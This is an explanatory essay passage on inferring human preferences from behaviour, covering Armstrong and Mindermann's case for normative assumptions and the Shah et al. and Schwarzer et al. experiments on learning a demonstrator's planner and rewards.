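Lewis thought that if someone proved that the known principles allowed two very different interpretations of Karl, this would show only that we hadn't yet found all the principles. Armstrong and Mindermann draw a similar lesson and call the missing principles normative assumptions, assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation of behaviour can supply.

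### Borrowing people's judgments

People often agree about what someone wants and when she has made a mistake. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. A program might be able to learn these assumptions from us.

Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of this idea. In the optimistic version, we give the program a few labelled examples, such as a case of bias and the statement that people are at least weakly rational. The program forms rough categories of preference, belief and bias, then uses them to learn much more from novels, encyclopedias and psychology papers.

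Writing and speech are also behaviour. Suppose Alice finishes her doughnuts and says that she meant to go to the café. Most of us would take her remark as evidence about what she wants, but the program can't use it until it has some reason to treat it as a sincere report. The greedy pair can explain the remark by adding a reward of 1 for making it, and the indifferent pair needs only another line in its list of what she does.

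In the pessimistic version, a few examples aren't enough, because wants and biases don't form separate groups. Armstrong argues that paying more after thinking of a high number is formally very similar to a taste for something, and not much like other biases such as hindsight bias. The program would then fit the labelled examples but misclassify new ones. A more intelligent program would have the same problem, because the fault is in the categories.

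Nobody has shown which version is closer to the truth. Even in the optimistic one, the program would learn how people judge each other, including any errors they share.

### Looking inside the agent

Behaviour isn't the only possible evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls her opponent's bet. The opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing confidently. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and her call fits both.

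Her method of deciding could show which is right. In one case, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. So two agents that behave identically can reach their decisions differently, and that difference can be evidence of what they want.

To use this evidence, the observer has to know what the parts of the method stand for. Helpful variable names make this easy in a program, but a brain has none. A companion post, also called *Learning human preferences*, describes a hypothetical agent made of three connected parts: beliefs, preferences and an action selector. If the parts are unlabelled, the observer could swap the labels for beliefs and preferences without changing the diagram. The observer could also draw the boundaries so that the action selector contains nearly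 everything and the other two parts only pass information along. This division is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler to describe than a sensible one.

More assumptions about what a preference is would narrow the choice. For instance, we expect preferences to change more slowly than beliefs, so a part of the agent that changes with every new observation probably holds beliefs. Internal evidence can be very informative once an observer accepts a few such assumptions. Lewis's interpreter knew every physical fact about Karl but still needed the principle of charity.

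### Learning the planner

A weaker hope is that an observer could make one or two broad assumptions and learn the rest of the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 12 simulated demonstrators. Six acted without noise. One of these was optimal, one was short-sighted, two were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and two discounted the future hyperbolically, in either the Naive or the Sophisticated way. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise. All 12 moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties.

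The planner was a neural network whose structure resembles the usual calculation of action values. Shah and colleagues assumed that each demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids, and tried two methods of learning how:

1. With known rewards, the program sees 7,000 policies along with the rewards behind them. It adjusts the network until its moves match the demonstrator's. It then keeps the network fixed and looks for the rewards that best explain another 1,000 policies.
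2. Without known rewards, the program first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies. This builds in the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

To score each method, they planned perfectly for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. The table averages their results for the demonstrators without and with noise:

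| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann planner | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation that assumes a nearly optimal planner | 95.8% | 48.1% |

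Learning from scratch almost completely failed to recover the rewards, but it gave the best predictions. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal and 62.0% for the one that used known rewards. This is the danger Christiano described, that a program free to choose both the planner and the rewards can become very good at predicting someone while learning almost nothing about what she wants.

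Both methods with an extra assumption did well across all 12 demonstrators, whereas each fixed assumption did badly on one group. But for demonstrators without noise, learning the planner did no better than assuming it was optimal, so the table gives little sign that the program learned their systematic biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator often reaches the best square anyway, and a robot that knows which square is best can go there and stay. The clearest gains were for demonstrators with both noise and hyperbolic discounting. With known rewards, the program scored about 99% for them, while the network that imitated a Boltzmann planner scored about 76%.

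Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate network instead of an exact calculation. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation did best even when its assumption was wrong. For noisy demonstrators, it did far worse than either method of learning the planner. A fairer comparison would have included an exact calculation that allowed for the right amount of noise, which they didn't test. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may not plan the same way from task to task.

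A later method drops the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. The network can also learn from behaviour that isn't an attempt to earn the reward, such as a gesture, as long as people use it consistently. They report that the method comes close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' test, and that on simulated robot-arm tasks it infers rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allow.

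They also prove that with enough data the method makes the best possible use of the observed behaviour, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy. If someone's behaviour barely depends on what she wants, even the best possible guess is little better than the average reward in the training examples. The proof also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples, so it doesn't cover a network trained on people fetching objects in a kitchen and then applied to the same people choosing a career.

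The network can learn from these examples instead of relying on a theory of rationality, because each one pairs a person's behaviour with what she wanted. In a laboratory, researchers can supply this information by telling people what to aim for. Outside the laboratory, someone has to judge what people wanted, and that judgment depends on the labeller's normative assumptions.
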